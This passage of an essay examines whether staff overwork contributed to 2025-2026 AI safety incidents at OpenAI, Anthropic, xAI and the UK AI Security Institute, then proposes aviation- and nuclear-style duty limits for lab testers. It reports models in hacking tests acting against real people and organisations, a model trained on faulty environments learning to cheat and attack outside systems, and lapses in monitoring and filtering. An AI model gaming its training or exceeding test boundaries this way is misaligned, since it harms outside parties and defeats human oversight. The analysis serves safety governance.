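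Someone could have checked the connection before each test, but there is no evidence that anyone skipped this check for lack of time. Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself, so a second check apparently wasn't planned.

The errors also lasted a long time. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The fourth incident dated from January and came to light only in August. In a separate lapse, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Fatigue could lead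 an engineer to make a mistake in one bad week, but it doesn't explain why the mistake would go unnoticed for the next eleven months.

There is better evidence of overload in another part of Anthropic's work. Labs train models partly on simulated tasks, called environments, that reward success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 its staff were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag, and faults began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze changes for about a month and reviewed the environments, flagging more than 10 percent of those in use. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer.

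Faulty training environments can teach a model to cheat. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them, the model attacked outside systems in simulations to complete its tasks. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree, but because of this experiment the company suspects that the faults it missed may have contributed to the real incidents.

This is probably the closest any lab has come to documenting the whole chain from overloaded reviewers to an incident, but the evidence is weak in places. Anthropic doesn't say that reviewers dismissed flags because they had too many to read, and the reviewers may simply have misjudged them. In its later assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause for its models' tendency to explain away evidence, and that tendency didn't become more common during training. Better vetting might also have made little difference while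 the tests were still connected to the internet.

One case, Anthropic's own search for incidents, meets all three conditions. Staff were short of time, a check failed for that reason, and a fuller check found what the first had missed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and, because of the volume and its wish to disclose quickly, relied on AI agents to find those with internet access. The agents overlooked some, so Anthropic missed the fourth incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts found all four. Anthropic also says that haste led it to make overly strong claims in July about what its models had believed. The haste was defensible, since the affected companies needed to know. Anthropic doesn't mention overtime.

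The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Staff had also misconfigured some of the instructions, so the task falsely appeared to the agents to have no legitimate solution, and nobody was monitoring the test live. The activity began on Saturday, July 25. A general security alert exposed it the following Tuesday morning, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

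Reporters have described strain among AISI's testers, some of whom went on stress leave, but nothing published links the staff on leave to this test. Overworked people might well put off reopening an old decision, but so might relaxed people who had never had trouble with the setting before. Ordinary code review stopped the most serious attempt. A person who maintained the software that an agent was trying to corrupt read its proposed change and refused it.

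### Verdicts, and what silence is worth

| Incident | Stated cause | Evidence of crunch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores outweighed testers' doubts | Reports of short testing periods that month | Management choice |
| Grok's changed instructions, May 2025 | Unauthorised change that got round review | The hour, 3:15 a.m. | Not crunch |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Outdated instructions reactivated by an update | Late-night change two days before a launch | Possible but unproven |
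| Grok's sexualised images, early 2026 | No detailed explanation in January | Departures of safety staff | Management choice more likely |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unknown software flaws, cheating, missing monitors, poor escalation | Weekend alerts, quick restart of tests | Unproven; weak rules explain more |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Partner's misconfiguration, models' behaviour | Overloaded vetting of training tasks | Overload may have contributed; long hours unproven |
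| Anthropic's first search for incidents, July 2026 | Volume and the wish to disclose quickly | Anthropic's own account | Time pressure, but no sign of long hours |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Open internet, faulty instructions, no live monitoring | Reported stress among staff, not linked to this test | Unproven; an outdated decision explains more |

Companies seldom record staff hours in these reports, so the lack of proof that crunch contributed to incidents is only weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose fatigue contributes to 30 of every 100 incidents and companies mention it in only three of those 30. Fatigue would then have contributed to 27 of the 97 incidents whose reports don't mention it, or 28 percent, so the absence of a mention would barely lower the estimate from 30 percent. If investigators routinely collected work and sleep records and detected fatigue in 27 of the 30 cases,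 it would have contributed to only three of the 73 incidents whose reports don't mention it, or about 4 percent.

Companies also have reasons not to disclose overwork. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack involved outside lawyers, and a company that may face legal claims gains nothing by volunteering that its staff were exhausted. Anthropic's silence on hours is perhaps slightly stronger evidence that long hours weren't a factor, because it has admitted to time pressure before, in its account of testing Opus 4.6.

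An outside inquiry could determine whether crunch contributed to an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish root causes and judge whether a company's remedies would address them, which could take weeks or months. To test for crunch, investigators would need on-call rosters, the number of alerts each person handled and when that person last had a day off. METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, during which employees may share confidential information with it, so it could at least ask them about crunch.

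The terms of access matter too. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the METR and Redwood report, accused OpenAI of taking full credit for an independent investigation while imposing extremely restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents.

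### What the organisations changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but didn't say how many. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model most responsible for the attack. On August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also delayed GPT-6 Astra, which it released eight days later.

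Several of OpenAI's new rules address the failures of late May and June. They clarify when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. A severe alert now pages people at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the default on June 27, when the test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. It also makes a tired responder at 3 a.m. more likely to stop something harmless than to let something dangerous continue. But the rule adds night work, and OpenAI is developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

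Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Outside testers must now commit to checking that each test is sealed off before it starts, confirming that the task can be solved, telling the model what is out of bounds and monitoring the test as it runs. AISI has adopted similar measures and will require staff to justify internet access. It listed an update on this work on October 1 and a study of the model's behaviour on October 23.

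Anthropic's largest reassignment of staff came in the spring, before the July incidents. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. The incidents occurred in those evaluations, so the extra staff did not help prevent them.

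Outside testing also remained a weak point for OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that on July 29, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, its models went beyond their intended boundaries in a hacking test involving the evaluation company Irregular. OpenAI then said it would review how outside groups test its models, including their requests for internet access.

xAI's changes after May 2025 were less effective. It promised extra checks on Grok's instructions, published them online and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The antisemitic posts appeared less than two months later.

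These remedies concern software, monitoring and authority, and the published summaries don't include any limit on working hours. The pauses show that the labs can stop work even when it sets them back, but they also create a backlog. At the end of August, some of Anthropic's riskier environments were still waiting for manual review, and the reviewers may well belong to the group that couldn't keep up in the spring.

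## Aviation's fatigue rules and how an AI lab could use them

After the incidents of 2026, the labs changed who could stop a test and who had to watch it, but they announced no limit on how long those people could work. Airlines have had such limits for decades. ICAO's *Fatigue Management Approaches* recognises two ways for an airline to manage fatigue. It can obey fixed limits on hours or run its own programme for finding and reducing fatigue, called a fatigue risk management system (FRMS). An AI lab could copy either, but it would probably do better to start with the fixed limits.

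### Limits on pilots' hours

The American limits for passenger pilots, known as Part 117, appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022). They apply to the flight duty period, which begins when a pilot has to report for work and ends when the aircraft parks after the last flight. Tasks the pilot did earlier for the airline also count, unless the pilot has had a full rest since. The longest permitted period depends on when it starts, because people perform worst in the early hours, and on how many flights it includes, because take-offs and landings are the most demanding part of the job. These are some of the limits, in hours, for a pilot who is used to local time and has no relief crew:

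| Start of duty | One flight | Four flights | Seven or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 to 5:59 a.m. | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 5 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 9 |

An airline can schedule up to 19 hours if it carries four pilots and has good bunks for them to sleep in.

Before a duty period, a pilot must have at least 10 hours off, including a chance to sleep for eight hours without interruption. Each pilot must also have 30 consecutive hours free of all duty in every 168 hours. Because this is a rolling week, an airline can't avoid the limit by splitting a long stretch of work between two calendar weeks. The federal regulation *Cumulative limitations* (eCFR, 2012) caps flight duty at 60 hours in any 168 and 190 in any 672. The second cap averages 47.5 hours a week over four weeks, so a pilot who works 60 hours in one week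 has to work less in others.

Before each flight, every pilot must also declare that they are fit to fly, and neither the pilot nor the airline may go ahead if the pilot is too tired to do the job safely. *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the final rule, calls this a joint responsibility, with the airline providing enough time for sleep and the pilot using it to sleep. The FAA had also proposed that airlines assess each pilot's fitness, but it dropped this after airlines and others commented on the draft.

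If bad weather or a mechanical fault disrupts the schedule before take-off, the captain and the airline can agree to extend the duty period by up to two hours. An extension of more than 30 minutes is allowed only once before the pilot's next 30-hour break, and the airline must report it to the FAA within 10 days. If the cause was within the airline's control, the airline must also explain how it will prevent a repeat, and make that change within 30 days. Pilots already in the air may exceed the limits by as much as they need to land safely.

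### The Colgan Air crash and the cargo exemption

Congress ordered the FAA to write these rules after a crash that the rules might well not have prevented. On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing 50 people. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. According to the NTSB's *Fatigue and Commuting*, a presentation from the accident investigation, he had spent the night in a crew room and used a company computer at 3:10 a.m. The first officer had travelled across the country overnight, sleeping on planes and in the crew room. Neither had exceeded the flight and duty time limits in force at the time.

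In its *Aircraft Accident Report*, the NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but that it could not determine how much this had contributed to their mistakes. According to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot’s Actions Caused Colgan Crash*, the chair, Deborah Hersman, wanted to list fatigue as a contributing factor. Fellow board member Robert Sumwalt replied that the crew could have been tired without this affecting how they flew, and his view prevailed.

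A 2004 crash at Kirksville, Missouri, supports limits on duty hours. Thirteen people died, and the NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably contributed. The pilots had rested poorly, started early and made several flights in a long, demanding day. The FAA's Part 117 now sets shorter duty limits for early starts and for days with many flights.

The FAA left cargo airlines out of the rule, although many of their pilots fly at night. It estimated that the rule would cost passenger airlines $390 million over ten years and bring $376 million to $716 million in benefits. It put the cost of including cargo airlines at another $306 million and the value of preventing a fatal cargo crash at only $20 million to $33 million, because such a crash usually kills only the crew. The Independent Pilots Association, a union of cargo pilots, sued, and the FAA found errors in its own analysis. Its revised figures,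 in the Federal Register (2014), made the case for including cargo even weaker, with costs of about $452 million and benefits of $3 million to $10 million. The Safe Skies Act of 2026, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would extend the passenger rule to cargo pilots. The union's campaign page, *One Level of Safety*, argues that fatigue is no less dangerous when the aircraft carries packages.

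The union is right about fatigue, but the FAA was considering how many people a tired pilot might kill. By that test, the people who check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon are more like passenger pilots than cargo pilots, because their mistakes would harm members of the public. Nobody can yet do the FAA's calculation for an AI lab, because nobody knows how often tired testers miss something dangerous.

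### Fatigue risk management

Under a fixed 14-hour limit, 14 hours of duty counts as safe and 14 hours and ten minutes as unsafe, however well the pilot slept. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes fixed limits as a single defence that ignores differences between operations and between people. A fatigue risk management system (FRMS) is meant to account for these differences. ICAO's *Manual for the Oversight of Fatigue Management Approaches* (2016), usually known as Doc 9966, divides an FRMS into four components.

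First, the airline writes a policy that assigns responsibilities, and keeps records. Second, it looks for fatigue hazards. It can do this predictively, by examining a planned schedule before anybody works it; proactively, by monitoring crews with surveys, sleep diaries, wrist-worn activity monitors and short reaction tests; or reactively, by investigating whether fatigue played a part after something has gone wrong. The third component is safety assurance, in which the airline uses audits and trends to check whether the measures work and whether a change in the business has created new risks. The fourth is training and communication. Part 117 requires annual fatigue training for pilots, schedulers and the managers who oversee the schedulers.

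In the United States, an airline may exceed the fixed limits only if the FAA has approved a fatigue risk management system (FRMS) that is at least as safe as the limits. IFALPA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation, stresses that ICAO's standards require a country to have fixed, science-based limits before it lets airlines use an FRMS. The NTSB similarly regards fatigue management plans as a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it.

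Airlines often use computer models to predict how alert pilots will be on a planned schedule. The models use the roster to estimate when a pilot will probably sleep, then calculate alertness hour by hour, usually with a version of the two-process model. The FAA also relied on modelling for Part 117. It found that performance fell substantially after a third consecutive night of flying, but that pilots could manage five nights if they had a chance to sleep for two hours during each one. The rule therefore allows three consecutive nights without such breaks and five with them.

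These models estimate sleep from time off, so they overestimate how rested a pilot is if he spends that time in a crew room. They predict how an average person will perform, although people differ greatly in how well they cope with lost sleep, and they usually leave out workload. They also don't set a limit on acceptable fatigue, so an airline that dislikes a result can choose a higher limit. An AI lab would have a more basic problem. Airlines can enter working hours into a model because they publish rosters well in advance, but an engineer who stays until a test works has no finishing time to enter.

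### Whether the rules work

There is good evidence that very long duty periods are risky, but much less evidence that rules against them have prevented accidents. Goode (2003) compared American airline accidents involving human error with the hours that pilots normally worked. About 5 percent of the accidents happened to pilots who had been on duty for 13 hours or more, but only about 1 percent of pilots' duty hours came that late in a duty period. There were few accidents, so the true ratio could be considerably higher or lower than five to one.

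The effect of Part 117 is nearly impossible to see in the accident record, because the airlines it covers had no fatal passenger crash between the Colgan accident and January 2014, when the rule took effect. Limits on hours also can't ensure that pilots rest during their time off. In August 2013 a UPS cargo plane crashed at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The NTSB listed fatigue among the contributing factors and attributed the first officer's fatigue partly to how she had used her time off.

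The evidence for fatigue risk management systems (FRMS) is also indirect. In *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?*, Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research and found few studies of whole systems. They judged that the systems were likely to work because individual components had improved measures of fatigue and safety. But they warned that an FRMS is hard to run in an organisation that lacks money or a mature safety culture, and suggested that regulators let such organisations follow tight limits on hours instead. African Pilot's *ICAO pushes for stronger fatigue management in aviation* reports that even in aviation, many operators struggle to quantify fatigue risk or interpret the data they collect.

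The main reason for a lab to begin with fixed limits is that a company with no history of measuring fatigue could too easily design a fatigue risk management system (FRMS) that allowed whatever hours its staff already worked. Fixed limits are crude, but managers can apply them without any expertise in sleep, and staff can see when a manager has broken them.

### Nuclear plants and ordinary labour law

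The American rules for nuclear power plants are a closer model for a lab, because they cover people who watch screens, repair equipment and direct others. *LS-AA-119-1003 — Calculating Work Hours*, a study sheet for plant operators, lists the limits as 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. Workers must also have a 10-hour break between shifts and 34 consecutive hours off every nine days. A 996 schedule would only just comply in a single week, and it could not go on for long because the rule also requires a minimum number of days off.

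The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the nuclear industry's trade association, complained that the days-off requirement was so complex and inflexible that it had reduced the safety benefits of the rule (Federal Register, 2011). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then let plants choose a simpler alternative, an average of no more than 54 hours a week over periods of up to six weeks.

A plant can waive the limits for a particular worker only if a shift manager decides that the waiver is necessary to prevent or reduce a threat to safety or security, and a supervisor assesses the worker face to face. Being behind schedule is not a sufficient reason.

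The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been more lenient with whole plants. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK* reports that the NRC let some workers at the Palisades plant in Michigan follow the looser days-off rules for maintenance shutdowns for 60 days from January 6, 2026, or until the plant connected to the grid. It granted another exemption for March and April, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Workers Get Overtime Exemption for Two Months* (2026). The exemptions kept the limit of 72 work hours in seven days, but the NRC relaxed its days-off rule while the plant was preparing to generate power, which is roughly equivalent to a launch at an AI lab. Lab managers would have the same reasons to want exceptions, and no regulator would decide whether to grant them.

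Ordinary labour law is much weaker than aviation's fatigue rules. The US Fair Labor Standards Act sets no maximum working week for anyone aged 16 or over. It requires extra pay beyond 40 hours a week but exempts most well-paid professionals, probably including most technical staff at AI labs.

The European Union's Working Time Directive limits work to an average of 48 hours a week, usually measured over up to four months. Workers must also have 11 hours' rest a day and normally one day off a week, so the most they can normally work in a week is 78 hours, or six 13-hour days. Because the 48-hour limit is an average, someone could still work 78 hours a week for four weeks, then about 39 hours a week for the next 13. Countries can also exempt people who control their own time, and can let workers agree to exceed the average. Britain kept both the limit and the opt-out after it left the EU, so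 Google DeepMind's staff in London can agree to work more than 48 hours a week on average.

| Group | Longest day | Longest week | Longer-term limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US passenger pilots | 9 to 14 hours without a relief crew | 60 hours | 190 hours in four weeks |
| US nuclear workers | 16 hours | 72 hours | Set days off, or an average of 54 hours a week |
| Most EU workers | 13 hours | Normally 78 hours | An average of 48 hours a week |
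| Most US adults | None | None | None |

An engineer who works 90 hours in a sprint week would break all of these limits, though the United States sets none for ordinary adults.

### A launch with duty limits

A lab would first list the work the limits cover. In a regulatory guide, the NRC describes covered workers as people whose duties directly affect safety and security, whatever their job title. At a lab, those duties would be testing models for dangerous abilities and scoring the results, reading transcripts, approving changes to safeguards, signing the release decision and answering severe alerts. Most engineers seldom do any of these, so the limits would not affect most of the company.

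The lab would then log working hours for anyone about to do a listed task. The log would have to include all their work since their last full rest, as a pilot's does. Otherwise an engineer could spend 12 hours on a product and then start a hacking test with an empty log. The log should also count time on call, which matters more now that OpenAI pages staff about severe alerts at any hour. For a pilot on short-notice standby, Part 117 allows at most 16 hours from the start of standby to the end of the last flight.

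The next rule would bar people from approving anything on the list after a set time, such as 12 hours at work or 16 hours awake. The approval software could check the log, and staff would have to declare how long they had been awake. Sixteen hours is a reasonable place to start because lapses built up in the two-week sleep experiment when people were awake for longer than about that. A tired person should still always be able to stop a test or hold up a release, because a mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken approval.

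Each approval would also need a second reviewer who is rested. The Synergist's *Deciphering Fatigue Risk Management Systems* recommends a "buddy system", in which a colleague double-checks an employee's work, but the check is much weaker if the colleague is also tired. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain dangerous behaviour, and that a rested reader catches 90 percent of them and an exhausted one 60 percent. One rested reader misses two on average. Two exhausted readers working independently miss about three (0.4 × 0.4 × 20), while one rested and one exhausted reader miss fewer than one. If a lab has only tired people left, it would do better to send one of them home to sleep than to get a second signature.

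If staff reach their hour limits before the work is done, the lab has to delay the launch. Airlines routinely delay or cancel flights when a crew has run out of hours and no reserve crew is available. Without such delays, a lab's limits would leave rested people with too much to check, as in the ROSTERS hospital trial.

The delay can be short. Suppose five qualified people have 400 hours of testing left, or 80 hours each. They could finish in a week by working more than 11 hours every day. Under a 60-hour cap, each could work six 10-hour days, take a day off and work two more, finishing on the ninth day. The launch would slip by two days, or by less if the testers would have got as little done in the last 20 hours of an 80-hour week as the munitions workers did.

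These rules would change the hypothetical launch in which an engineer in her fourth 85-hour week forgot to give a model the tool it needed. She would have reached 60 hours by about the fifth day of each week, so she would not have been running the test at one on Monday morning. A rested colleague would have checked the settings before anyone recorded a pass. When the final version of the model arrived two days late, the testing lead could have pointed to her team's remaining hours to get those two days back.

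The limits would have done little for the reviewer who had 60 pull requests waiting and approved the one that turned off a filter, because he was overloaded and may not have been tired. Only the requirement for a second approval might have caught the mistake, and only if somebody had noticed that the change affected a safeguard. A lab would need a separate limit on how much each person reviews, such as a maximum number of lines or transcripts a day.

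Such a scheme would be most likely to fail through its exceptions. A lab could combine the two American rules by allowing extensions only to protect safety, as nuclear plants must, and requiring a report and a remedy for each one, as the FAA does. Someone with no responsibility for the launch date should decide whether to grant each extension.

### Reports and records

Limits on hours are more effective if people can admit they are tired. At nuclear plants, a worker who has been up all night with a sick child can declare herself unfit without fear of reprisals, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added this protection after finding in 2002 that some plants had made exhausted people work or had fired them for refusing.

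Aviation also collects reports through an outside body. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names. The FAA generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within 10 days. The NTSB also warned in its Colgan report that programmes for collecting flight data depend on confidentiality. AI labs could ask an outside evaluator to receive such reports, and should in any case keep the logs away from anyone who writes performance reviews. Where long hours bring prestige, staff might otherwise treat the logs as a scoreboard.

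With a year of records, a lab could build parts of a fatigue risk management system (FRMS). Before a launch, it could add up the remaining safety-critical work and compare it with the hours its qualified staff are allowed to work. During the launch, it could plant known faults and compare how often people catch them in the first and twelfth hours of a working day. Airlines can rarely measure errors this directly, so a lab could end up with better evidence for its limits on hours than the FAA had for its own.

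The records would also help after an incident. *Fatigue Risk Management Systems*, from the British rail regulator ORR, says a company may need only to add a few questions to its existing incident forms. Answers to questions about hours and sleep would have settled much of the doubt about the Hugging Face attack.

### Objections

Unlike pilots, engineers can work from home without anybody seeing. Nuclear plants have a small version of this problem, because experts sometimes give advice by telephone. Under the nuclear rule in the eCFR, a plant can leave unscheduled off-site work out of the count only if it totals no more than about 30 minutes in a break between shifts. A lab couldn't check off-site work perfectly, but it would only need to know about the hours before somebody approves something on the list, and it already records when people submit code and run tests. An engineer could still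 lie, as could a pilot who declares himself fit after a night in a crew room. The FAA accepted that weakness because it thought the alternatives were worse.

AI lab staff also have no licence to lose, but fatigue limits don't have to depend on one. The nuclear limits depend on the work people do, and an industry table by the NEI shows that they can cover contractors as well as employees. A licence does make it easier to refuse work, though. A pilot who is too tired to fly can tell her manager that taking off would be illegal. A tester at an AI lab can only cite company policy to people who can change it.

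The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. Part 117 limits duty to 190 hours in four weeks (672 hours), so keeping one rested person on duty at all times takes at least four people, and keeping two takes at least eight. A lab where only three people understand the hardest tests can't do either. It could have them work only during the day and leave overnight results until morning, which would delay each round of testing by several hours. It could also train more people between launches. If it did neither, managers would at least see from the limits that the launch depended on three people whom nobody could replace if they became ill.

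Shorter shifts also mean more handovers. A lab could copy the standard handover format that hospitals use. It could also borrow the FAA's exception for pilots in the air, so that someone halfway through containing an incident could stay until a colleague was ready to take over, but could not then start on something new. Transcript reading and code review are much easier to hand over than a sick patient, because the transcripts and code don't change while the reviewer sleeps.

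A fatigue limit that covers a few dozen people and delays a launch by two days wouldn't change a lab's position in a race much, though a tester who believes that a rival will release a dangerous model first may still see it as a luxury. If the limit would set the lab back significantly, the lab has probably been relying on those people to work while exhausted for some time.

### Workload in AI rules

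The safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out which dangerous abilities the companies test for and what they will do if they find them. None of the frameworks limits how long testers may work or how much one person may review.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a fatigue rule for AI labs. The EU published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise adequate staff, money and computing power for the people who manage the most serious risks, and enough time for evaluations. They also promise to encourage a culture in which staff can challenge decisions. xAI, the company with the strongest reputation for long hours, signed this chapter in 2025, while Meta declined to sign any of the code. A regulator could decide that a team working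 90-hour weeks does not have adequate staff, but the code sets no limit on hours that would require it to.

American state laws deal with disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who work on such risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but a tester who said she was too tired to approve a result might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law regulates working hours. The deadlines are reasonable because the public needs to know quickly, but the people who have to meet them will often have just spent several nights dealing with the incident.

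SB 53 could still help to enforce limits on hours. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab wrote a 60-hour cap for its testers into its framework, California's attorney general could presumably act when the lab ignored it. That would answer the objection that no regulator would enforce such a rule, but it also gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep the cap out of the framework. A lab that isn't ready to include a cap there could start by reporting in each system card how many safety-critical approvals came from people who were over its own limit.
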